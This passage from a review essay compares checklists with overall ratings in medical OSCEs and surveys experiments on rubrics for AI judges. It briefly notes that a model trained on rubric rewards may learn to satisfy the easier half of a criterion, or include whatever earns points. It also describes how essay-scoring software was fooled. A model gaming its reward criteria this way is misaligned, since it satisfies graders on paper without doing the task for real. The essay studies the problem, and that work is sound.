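For the six inexperienced raters, the coefficients were 0.42 for checklists and 0.70 for ratings. The checklist did not bring them close to the experienced raters, although a list of observable actions might be expected to help beginners most. All of these estimates are rough because they come from only 12 students. The raters always filled in the checklist first, which may have made their ratings more careful.

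Regehr and colleagues tested that last possibility in 1998 with 53 surgical residents (qualified doctors training as surgeons) at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while a second surgeon gave only an overall rating. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the rating that followed it and 0.85 for the rating given without a checklist. They concluded that completing the checklist first did not make the rating more reliable or more valid.

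In other examinations, the two formats were about equally reliable. In a 1996 experiment with 96 medical students, examiners scored 39 of them with detailed checklists and the other 57 with a single overall rating per station. The formats were equally reliable, both between raters and across eight stations. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) compared checklists with ratings of competence, communication, knowledge and empathy for three groups of final-year students in Riyadh. Reliability across stations in the three groups was 0.80, 0.43 and 0.76 with checklists, and 0.77, 0.46 and 0.73 with ratings. It depended far less on the format than on which students and stations were involved.

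The two scores in Riyadh also had a correlation of 0.86, but the same physician gave both, so an examiner who liked a performance could have been generous on each. In the 2015 review, the average correlation between the formats was 0.76. Checklists and overall ratings therefore measure much of the same thing, but some candidates could still do much better on one than on the other.

### Why raters can disagree about a checklist

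Examiners can disagree even when they score a list of yes-or-no items. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied Dutch residents at the end of a two-week emergency course. Each resident treated one simulated patient. The examiner used a case-specific checklist of 7 to 11 critical decisions, such as recognising a blocked airway, and marked whether each was correct and whether it was timely. The examiner also gave an overall rating from 1 to 10.

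Eight qualified instructors later scored videos of 22 residents. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.30 on the checklist for correct decisions, 0.39 on the checklist for timely decisions, and 0.50 on the overall rating. Dankbaar and colleagues calculated that a reliability of 0.80 would take 13 raters with the correctness checklist, five with the timeliness checklist, and four with the overall rating.

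The raters included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians. When Dankbaar and colleagues discussed the results with them, the raters disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. So a rater's judgment of whether an item was done may depend on how important they think it is. One who thinks an item is unimportant may credit a rough attempt at it, while another insists on the full procedure.

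The low figures probably also have a statistical cause. The videos came from two cases, a diabetic emergency and a burn, on which residents in the full study met 92% and 96% of the checklist items on average. With so little difference between residents, restriction of range would lower the intraclass correlation even if the raters made few mistakes. Dankbaar and colleagues concluded that examiners should replace checklists with broader scales, but two easy checklists are weak evidence for that recommendation.

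In a third case, a patient in shock from blood loss, residents met only 40% of the checklist items, yet their average overall rating was 7.44, almost the same as for the diabetic emergency (7.44) and the burn (7.47). Perhaps the case was harder and examiners made allowances for that, or perhaps the checklist included steps they didn't think a competent doctor had to take. Since the case had only one checklist, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

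Checklist length seems to matter less than one might expect. For *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, researchers filmed a student acting out four scripted consultations, with some items done well and others badly. Four emergency physicians watched the recordings repeatedly to decide the correct mark for each item. Adding 20 items to a core list of 20 had no apparent effect on observers' accuracy or on their agreement with one another.

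### Do experts lose marks on checklists?

The best-known criticism of checklists is that they trivialise expertise. Panels tend to choose actions that an examiner can easily see and count, so the list describes a thorough consultation. A beginner who doesn't know which questions matter asks all of them. An experienced doctor notices something early, asks the few questions that separate the likely diagnoses, and skips the rest. The experienced doctor loses a mark for each skipped question, and so may score lower than the beginner.

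Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each held 15-minute interviews with two actors playing psychiatric patients. An examiner scored every interview with a yes-or-no checklist and an overall rating. The practising physicians scored significantly worse than the students and residents on the checklists, but significantly better on the overall ratings.

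Hodges and colleagues also asked candidates for a diagnosis two minutes into each interview and again at the end. Accuracy improved in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. The physicians therefore seem to have diagnosed equally well while covering fewer of the listed items, which supports the claim that some items were unnecessary. But the evidence that the physicians performed better comes from the examiners' overall ratings, not from diagnostic accuracy, and examiners may have been able to tell from a candidate's age or manner who was experienced.

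Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for better checklist items by coding every utterance in videotaped interviews from three groups of the same size, including students and physicians. Questions made up 76% of what students said and 67% of what physicians said. Physicians spent more of the interview on statements such as empathic comments, information and summaries, but only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers judged the signs of expertise too subtle to count and classify. A checklist writer could add "summarises the patient's account", but a candidate can do that at the wrong moment and still earn the mark.

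In 2019, Wood and Pugh pointed out that the general belief that checklists miss expertise came mainly from those two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three rounds of an internal medicine examination for first- to fourth-year residents. At 13 stations, checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed a rise in overall ratings but not in checklist scores.

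This is good evidence that checklists can sometimes detect growing competence. It is weaker evidence against the 1999 result, where the group that lost marks had finished training and was in practice. Fourth-year residents still sit examinations regularly, and may not yet have picked up the shortcuts that lose marks on a checklist. Interviewing a psychiatric patient may also reward flexibility more than internal medicine examination tasks do.

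Results from tests of technical skills fall in between. In Regehr and colleagues' surgical examination, checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, so the checklists did measure growing skill. Adding the overall rating raised this to 71%. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasounds, both formats distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. Its items had five-point scales, so examiners could record how well a physician did each step.

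In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) argue that critics often have an outdated kind of checklist in mind. At the British medical school they studied, a station typically has 13 items with different weights. Some items combine several small actions into one broader judgement, such as the quality of a prescribing decision, which the examiner marks as inadequate, adequate or excellent. Others give partial credit, so a blood pressure reading within 5% of the true value earns full marks and one within 10% earns some.

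To see whether the weights mattered, Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year examination of about 260 students with a simpler scheme, which gave one point per item and generally no partial credit. The outcome changed for eight students (3%), which they estimate is 30% of borderline cases, assuming that about a tenth of students are near the pass mark. The original scheme also matched examiners' overall grades more closely, which is an improvement only if those grades are good. Because the simpler scheme removed partial credit as well as weights, the comparison doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

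These studies suggest that a long list of yes-or-no questions works worst when skilled people can reach a good result in different ways. It works better when competent people nearly all follow the same steps, or when the examiner can also record how well the candidate did each step.

### Candidates who know what earns marks

Candidates prepare for the marking scheme they expect. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which some students expected a checklist and others expected overall ratings. Each group scored higher than the other on the marking scheme it expected. The students expecting a checklist asked many closed (yes-or-no) questions to gather as much information as possible, while those expecting ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to building a relationship with the patient.

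Asking everything makes sense when a question on the checklist earns a point and an irrelevant one only takes up time. (The same incentive arises when developers train AI models on criteria that reward an answer for containing something.) Knowing the format changed how the students treated the patient, even though they had not cheated or seen the checklist.

Gotzmann, De Champlain and colleagues (2016), in *Cheating in OSCEs*, tested what happens when candidates know more than that. They randomly divided 76 third-year medical students into three groups before an eight-station examination. One group received no information, another a list of the station topics, and the third detailed information about the content. The average scores, in percent, were as follows:

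| Type of score | No information | Topics only | Detailed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 60.3 | 64.9 | 79.1 |
| Rating scales | 77.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Oral questions | 48.6 | 64.3 | 88.8 |

Detailed information raised checklist scores by 18.8 percentage points and ratings by only 5.5. Students who knew just the topics did almost as well on the ratings as those who knew the details, so the extra knowledge earned checklist marks without making the performance look much better to the raters. The ratings started higher and had less room to rise, which may account for part of the gap. Some of the checklist gain may also have been real, since a student who knows that a station requires a certain examination will carry it out, which would benefit a real patient. But that student might not think of it for the next patient without being given the details. Other research on leaked examinations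 has had mixed results, according to *The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes*.

Teachers adapt to rubrics as well. Popham describes teachers who become so absorbed in one multistep mathematics problem that they teach its solution rather than problem-solving. The 2018 review of higher-education rubrics warns about criteria such as "has three sources", which a student can satisfy with any three, however poor. It recommends asking for relevant and credible sources instead. That is closer to what the teacher wants, but it requires more judgement from markers, so the rubric may improve agreement between them by less. Neither Popham nor the review measured how often students or teachers behave this way.

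Essay-marking software was even easier to exploit. Developers of early systems fitted a formula to grades from human readers, using only features that a computer could count or detect, such as length, vocabulary, and words that signal an argument. When students were simply trying to write well, these features tended to accompany good writing, so the software's grades were often close to the human ones.

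In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, told writing experts how its essay-scoring software, e-rater, worked and invited them to fool it. Two trained readers graded the same essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times, and received the top mark from e-rater.

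In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students to build the BABEL Generator, a program that turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. A commercial scoring system gave one of these essays 5.4 out of 6.

These essays show that a scoring method can fail badly once writers know what it counts, even if it previously agreed well with human readers. They are weaker evidence about item-specific rubrics, because the software applied much the same formula to every essay and could not detect nonsense. A human examiner would notice the repeated paragraphs at once, but with a strict checklist could do little about them unless an item covered repetition.

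## Do item-specific rubrics make AI judges more consistent?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a rubric more easily with AI judges than with human examiners. An examiner who has just filled in a checklist can't forget it before giving an overall rating, and checklists and overall ratings usually differ in more than one way. With an AI judge, researchers can have the same answer graded with a rubric and then without one, and the first grading doesn't affect the second. They can also easily remove one part of a rubric and leave the rest. In most of these experiments, it helped to tell the judge what a good answer to that particular question contains. It mattered less whether this came as a list of criteria or as a reference answer.

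### Taking a rubric apart

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026), Jhen-Ke Lin used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwan's national examinations, covering eight subjects. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it replies), producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of the six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times using the official marking standard, for a total of 3,456 grades.

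The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Among the models' own answers, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in how strictly judges graded explained 0.2%. Most of the remaining variance came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 when it answered with higher reasoning effort, but grading with higher effort changed a judge's average score by at most 0.006. More expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

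The 95.6% may overstate how well the judges tell good answers from weaker ones. Lin pooled the answers to all 24 questions, so if every model did well on one question and badly on another, that gap also counted as a difference between answers.

Lin found no sign that judges favoured long answers or answers from their own model family, either of which could also have made them disagree. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's overall and scored about the same (0.875 against 0.868). The longer answers to a question therefore probably scored higher because they covered more of what it asked for.

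Lin also argues that one judge is enough. The better argument for this is that the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in this version estimates the reliability of a single judge's score, was high at 0.92. Lin's reason is that the ICC was the same for panels of two judges and of six, but this version wouldn't rise with a larger panel anyway.

To find out how much the rubric contributed, Lin took the twelve questions with the most detailed marking standards and removed parts of those standards. The same six judges then graded the same answers again.

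| What the judge received | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. When Lin removed the answer too, the judges agreed much less and their scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

How much removing the guidance hurt depended on whether a judge could work out the answer itself. With the full rubric, the judges had clearly separated better answers from weaker ones on five of the twelve questions. Without any guidance, they still did so just as well on a mathematics question and a civics question. On the questions that a judge could only check against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to 30–36% of what it had been. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because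 a judge without the official answer has to work it out before grading. Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

Lin attributes nearly all of the benefit to the official answer. This goes slightly too far, because no judge received the criteria without the official answer. The experiment shows that criteria add little when a judge has the answer, but they might still be very useful when it doesn't. Also, three of the twelve questions were writing tasks with no official answer to keep or remove.

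### Judges that give every answer the same mark

The examination boards publish no criteria for six of the 24 questions. The ICC was only 0.466 on these, compared with 0.94–0.98 on the others. However, the judges did not disagree more when they had no rubric. The gap between the most generous and the strictest judge averaged 0.080 of full marks on these six questions, compared with 0.085–0.092 on the questions with detailed rubrics.

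The answers' scores varied much less on the six questions without criteria, where their standard deviation was 0.043, than on the rest, where it was 0.22–0.28. The judges gave every answer to those six questions much the same mark, so the low ICC came from restriction of range. Their scores were also most repeatable on those questions, because a judge that always gives an essay about 0.85 will give it a similar score when grading it again.

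The missing criteria may not have caused the low ICC. Five of the six questions were essays or translations, and Lin found the same flat scores on essays that had a rubric, even one with 26 levels. The six models' essays always scored within 0.04 of one another. The models may write equally well, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from better prose, and it's impossible to know which without human examiners' marks for the same essays. The low ICC is therefore weak evidence that rubrics help. The experiment on the twelve questions is much better evidence because it changed only the rubric.

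Even that experiment is small, and its results apply mainly to questions with known answers. It also lacks human marks, so it can show that the judges agreed with each other but not that an examiner would have agreed with them.

### Criteria without an answer key

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested criteria in isolation. They used BiGGen Bench (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of abilities such as planning, reasoning and revising a text, in which every question has its own rubric and reference answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how closely the five scores agreed (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well their average correlated with human scores.

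| What the judge received | GPT-4o: agreement with itself | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Llama: agreement with itself | Llama: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.824 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.909 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.758 | 0.346 |

The criteria or the reference answer alone provided most of the benefit, and adding the other brought a smaller gain. This suggests that they give the judge much of the same information. Llama gained more than GPT-4o. It was far behind GPT-4o without the criteria or reference answer, but nearly caught up when given both.

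Criteria were somewhat more useful than a reference answer here, unlike in Lin's experiment. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. The official answer determines most of the marks for a physics question with one correct result, but there are many good ways to plan a trip, and a judge can't learn from one good plan which features the others need. The two experiments also measured different things, since Lin looked at agreement between judges and Yamauchi and colleagues looked at agreement with people.

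The judges' consistency barely changed. GPT-4o gave nearly the same score each time even with no criteria and no reference answer, but those scores matched human scores much less closely. A developer who checked only for consistency would have concluded that the rubric was unnecessary.

This stability partly depended on the judge writing out its reasoning before scoring. When GPT-4o had to score immediately, removing the criteria lowered its agreement with itself from 0.912 to 0.818. On EvalBiasBench, a set of questions that tests judges for known biases, removing the criteria made no difference to immediate scores, but removing the reference answer lowered agreement from 0.855 to 0.647.

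### Specific criteria against generic ones

These results don't show that the criteria have to be written for the question, because a judge with any criteria might do better than a judge with none. Kim and colleagues tested this directly on BiGGen Bench, using judges that are now out of date. They compared the benchmark's question-specific criteria with broad ones, such as helpfulness, and with an intermediate set designed for particular skills. For a mathematics problem, a question-specific criterion might be whether the solution repeatedly substitutes the variables to reduce the number 560.

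Specific criteria gave the highest correlation with human scores for both judges, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on GPT-4's feedback. The smaller model with specific criteria did better than GPT-4 Turbo with broad ones. But the skill-level criteria did worse than the broad ones, so agreement with human scores didn't rise steadily with specificity. Kim and colleagues suggest that the skill-level criteria fitted these questions poorly because they were designed for a different benchmark. A moderately specific criterion can be worse than a vague one if it makes the judge focus on the wrong thing.

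Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, ran a similar comparison on HealthBench, with judges of several sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each judge assessed a good and a bad response to the same health question under one of four conditions:

- no rubric, just a single score
- five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 criteria that many questions share
- the physicians' criteria for that particular question

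The judges picked the good response most often when they used criteria written for the question. They did less well with the 37 shared criteria, but still better than with no rubric. Judges often marked both responses as meeting the coarser criteria, which produced ties. So with generic criteria, as with the flat essay marks in Lin's study, judges may agree well enough but fail to distinguish between the answers.

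The bad responses made this test fairly easy for specific criteria. Dhole and Agichtein created them by having a model answer each question while following rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions. A response to someone with a fever might contain advice for a broken wrist. It could be clear, polite and full of true statements, but it would miss most of what the physicians had listed. Two competent answers to the same question would usually be harder to tell apart.

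Gunjal and colleagues created subtler pairs by having OpenAI's o3 worsen about 3,000 expert answers from HealthBench, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing exact advice with generalities. People then checked that the edited versions were worse. Judges of various sizes rated the answers from 1 to 10, either with an item-specific rubric or with only the question. Every judge picked the better answer more often with the rubric. The smaller judges improved most, narrowing their gap with the larger ones.

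This design may have exaggerated the gain, because the rubrics were probably based on the same answers that the judges were meant to prefer. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and HealthBench supplies one expert answer per question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried rubrics written without a reference answer, which avoids this problem. Those rubrics helped less but still worked better than no rubrics, so matching the reference doesn't explain the whole benefit.

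The judges in that experiment were never given a generic rubric, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from specificity. Gunjal and colleagues cite a study by Pathak and colleagues, which found that AI graders scored programming exercises more accurately and more consistently with question-specific rubrics than with one checklist for all questions.

### A rubric can be specific in name only

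A rubric written for a single question can still be generic. Dhole and Agichtein give the example of a woman in labour at a small rural health post, with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria include working with the staff to arrange transport, lifting her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, wrote a rubric from the question alone. Its criteria included urgent transfer, a list of warning signs and clear steps for contacting emergency services. These would suit many medical emergencies.

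The model's rubric also gave negative points for some good behaviour, such as *avoiding* advice on home treatment. A judge that read this literally would penalise a safe answer. Mistakes like this may help explain why the same responses scored an average of −0.04 with the model's rubrics and 0.37 with the physicians'.

Across 300 questions, scores from the model's rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. When Dhole and Agichtein showed the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions before it wrote its own, the correlation rose to 0.55. Scores from the new rubrics were also better for identifying the good response, though the rubrics often repeated the same point in different words.

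### When a checklist makes little difference

The least favourable results come from Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no checklists for each question in six different ways. Eight judges used them to choose the better response in each of 885 pairs and to score 250 single responses from 1 to 5.

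Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that judges need a checklist only in difficult cases. They had each judge assess a response or pair ten times without a checklist, and added one only if the ten results were inconsistent. They tested eight judges with six kinds of checklist, and this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when judges compared pairs, but in none when they scored single responses.

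Whether checklists helped also depended on the task. When choosing between two responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. In the scoring test, most judges did better with some kinds of checklist than with none, and worse with others. No single way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

One of the six methods told GPT-4o to consider possible correct answers while writing the checklist. For a question about the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the ordinary checklist asked whether the response applied the power rule correctly, while the more specific one asked whether it reached 4x + 5, which is the correct answer. The more specific checklists worked best for GPT-4o in both tests, but they worked worst for one of the smaller judges when it scored single responses.

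These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, since checklists only slightly improved the small judges' choices between pairs. The difference may arise because GPT-4o wrote these checklists without a reference answer, so they could only contain what it could infer from the question. Most of the questions were also open-ended, which left less to check against a known answer.

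The human scores in the scoring test were noisy too. The three experts correlated with one another at only 0.353 on the easier questions and 0.519 on the harder ones, and a judge can't match people closely when they differ that much. Furuhashi and colleagues also inspected 102 checklist items that had lowered a judge's agreement with people, and more than 85% looked reasonable. So an item can describe a real merit and still move the judge's score away from the human one if people gave that merit little weight.

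More detailed prompts can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether the answers in 600 question-and-answer pairs were correct. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. Scores from a study that uses detailed instructions therefore aren't directly comparable with scores from one that uses brief instructions.

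### Judges have to share the rubric

AI judges can become much less consistent with one another when each writes its own tailored rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade responses to 100 writing tasks. In one condition, each judge wrote a rubric after recalling relevant knowledge about the type of writing and considering its own likely biases. For a Gothic horror story, this produced criteria such as "Restraint in Revelation" where the standard rubric had "Grammar".

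In another condition, every judge used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote its own criteria under them. In a third, Claude wrote a full rubric for the other two judges. The table shows the correlation between Gemini's and GPT's scores for responses from two models.

| Model that wrote the responses | Each judge's own rubric | Shared headings, own criteria | Claude's rubric |
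|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Giving judges the same five generic headings raised agreement far more than replacing their own criteria with a common set. The higher agreement doesn't mean the headings made the scores better. If one judge grades a story on its sense of dread and another on its ambiguity, their scores may differ even if both are right. Shared headings at least make them assess the same broad qualities.

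A full shared rubric didn't always make the judges more consistent, either. When all three judges used one fixed rubric per task, the correlation between Gemini and GPT fell to 0.42 and 0.31, while Claude's correlations with each of them were between 0.67 and 0.75. A rubric's effect on consistency can therefore vary a lot with the pair of judges.

Song, Zheng and Xu also report that their knowledge-based rubrics raised agreement on educational and academic writing, by 0.22 and 0.27, and lowered it by 0.06 on literature. They suggest that the first two fields have professional standards that judges can recall, while literary taste varies. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between fields needs confirmation, because agreement across all tasks fell by 0.14 for one model's responses and 0.22 for the other's. It's hard to see how overall agreement could fall that far if it rose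 in some fields and barely fell in literature.

### What the judge needs to know

The strongest evidence is for telling the judge what a correct or good answer to the particular question contains. An official answer does this when there is only one right result. When many different answers could be good, specific criteria seem to work better, because they identify what those answers have in common. Splitting the grade into a list of criteria helps less by itself. In Dhole and Agichtein's experiment, good and bad responses often both met the five broad criteria listed.

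A specific criterion, such as "states the bleeding risk" in the ibuprofen example, works like a small piece of an answer key, so it should help most when the judge doesn't know the answer and can't work it out. That fits the larger gains for Llama and for the small judges on HealthBench, and the fact that Lin's judges managed the mathematics question without help. There is little evidence so far that a more detailed rubric helps judges distinguish good essays from better ones.

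Many of these experiments used judges from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models can answer more questions unaided. Lin tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only with the full rubric, so the study doesn't show how much worse either would do without the official answer.

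## Which features of a rubric add error?

A rubric that supplies the right knowledge can still lead a judge to the wrong verdict because of how it is written. Researchers have run good experiments on some design choices, such as how many levels a criterion should have, but the evidence on others, such as combining two requirements in one criterion, is mostly indirect.

### How many levels should a criterion have?

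*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, with at least 20 per question. Three commercial systems answered every question, and nine experts graded the 303 reports. Three AI judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

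The researchers compared judges with experts using macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict. Each F1 score combines how often the experts agreed when the judge gave that verdict with how often the judge agreed when the experts gave it. Macro F1 was 0.53–0.57 with three levels and 0.72–0.76 with two.

Sharma and colleagues converted the verdicts to a two-level scale by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", without having the judges grade again. This removed all the disagreements between those two verdicts. The measure also tends to give higher scores on shorter scales. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would get about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore come from the measure itself.

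Merging the levels lowered the three systems' scores by 6 to 8 points but left their order unchanged, so partial credit wasn't needed to rank them. However, merging is stricter on merits than on faults, because it removes both the credit for half-meeting a positive criterion and the penalty for half-committing a fault.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, grade answers to school science questions using two categories (correct or incorrect), then three, then five. Accuracy fell from 76% with two categories to 57% with five, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The judge most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", and it often gave irrelevant answers partial credit.

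Deng and colleagues also had the judge grade each answer ten times and kept only the grades on which most runs agreed. At the strictest agreement threshold, accuracy with two categories rose to 81%, and the judge still graded 86% of the answers. With five categories, accuracy reached only 64%, and the judge left nearly half the answers for a person to grade. The size of the drop may differ for a 1–5 rating, because the five categories aren't steps on a scale (one is "contradictory") and the study tested only one model.

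On a rating scale, a judge also has to know what people mean by each level. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive current models rate essays by language learners. The models chose the same level as the human raters 14–30% of the time, whereas the raters matched one another 51% of the time. On six of seven sets of rated texts, all three models gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written levels didn't mention. Rounding may also have contributed, because nearly half of the average human essay ratings fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

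More levels can still be useful. In Choi and colleagues' naturalness test, GPT-4o was far more consistent with five levels than with three. However, a judge can rank answers consistently without choosing the same levels a person would. Extra levels therefore seem safer for comparing answers than for deciding whether one answer passes.

### Two requirements in one criterion

In the ibuprofen rubric, the criterion "names an alternative painkiller and its daily limit" is worth 3 points. An answer that names paracetamol without a limit meets half of the criterion. If judges must answer yes or no, a strict judge gives 0 and a lenient one gives 3, even though both have read the answer correctly. A "partially satisfied" option would let them agree, but the score would not show which half was missing.

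Combining requirements in one criterion also makes the judge's random mistakes affect the score more. Suppose an answer contains both required parts and the judge has a 10% chance of overlooking each one, independently. The judge then awards the 3 points 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and nothing otherwise. If the rubric instead has two criteria worth 1.5 points each, the answer usually loses only half the points when the judge makes a mistake. The standard deviation of the score falls from 1.18 to 0.64, and the average rises from 2.43 to 2.70, closer to the correct 3.

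However, splitting a criterion changes what the rubric rewards. An answer that names a drug but no dose now earns 1.5 points, which is reasonable for paracetamol but could be a mistake for a drug that is dangerous at the wrong dose. A model in training may also learn to supply only the easier half of the criterion.

For *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 questions with model-written rubrics, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told the models to assess only one thing in each criterion. They did not test this rule separately, so it is unclear how much error compound criteria cause in practice.

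### Wording and examples

Some criteria are harder to apply than others. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the AI research systems on ResearcherBench, the two models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth.

Vague wording adds error, but judges can also err on clear-cut criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether a reply had followed an instruction. Four judges were 71–82% accurate on whether a reply kept to an assigned role, which is partly a matter of interpretation. Whether a reply put things in the required order is clear-cut, but GPT-4o was only 61% accurate at judging it, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-120b. Software could do some of these checks instead.

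*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a simple model to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without seeing the answers. The model did better than chance on criteria from both HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. The paper attributes this partly to ambiguous criteria. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable from the criteria, because answers meet easy criteria more often than demanding ones.

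Short examples inside a criterion help a little. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The examples raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points on a two-level grading scale and by 3 to 4 points on a three-level scale.

Showing the judge answers that people have already graded had a similarly small effect. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers before it marked students' chemistry answers, and its accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

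A clearer rubric may not be more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that a model's clarifications made judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole list?

HealthBench gives its judge one criterion per call. Giving it the whole rubric at once would take fewer calls, but the judge's verdict on a criterion can change when the prompt includes other criteria.

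Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, demonstrated this with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Six judges assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI models, first with one rule at a time and then with the whole list. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI gave a dose range and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57.

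Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when checked as part of the full list rather than alone, and almost all of these changes were towards leniency. In another example from Liao and colleagues, an AI urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone. When it checked the full list, it classed the AI's response as encouraging safe behaviour.

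The leniency isn't always an error. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge that sees only "Be creative" may fault a plain factual answer, but one that sees the other rules too can see that clear, direct answers can also be good. Liao and colleagues' experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy, because they had no correct verdicts to compare the judges' verdicts with.

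Their headline measure may also overstate the harm from longer lists. They call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule separately, where a single violation breaks the list. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. But a longer list gives the separate checks more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged a harmless answer on 2% of the rules it saw alone, it would raise at least one false alarm 4% of the time with two rules and 68% with 57. In those cases it would count as inconsistent even if its verdict on the full list was right. The changes on individual rules are better evidence, because false alarms can't accumulate there.

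Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. The judges' overall verdicts almost always followed from the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response, so they could combine verdicts correctly. But they interpreted the rules differently when they saw them together.

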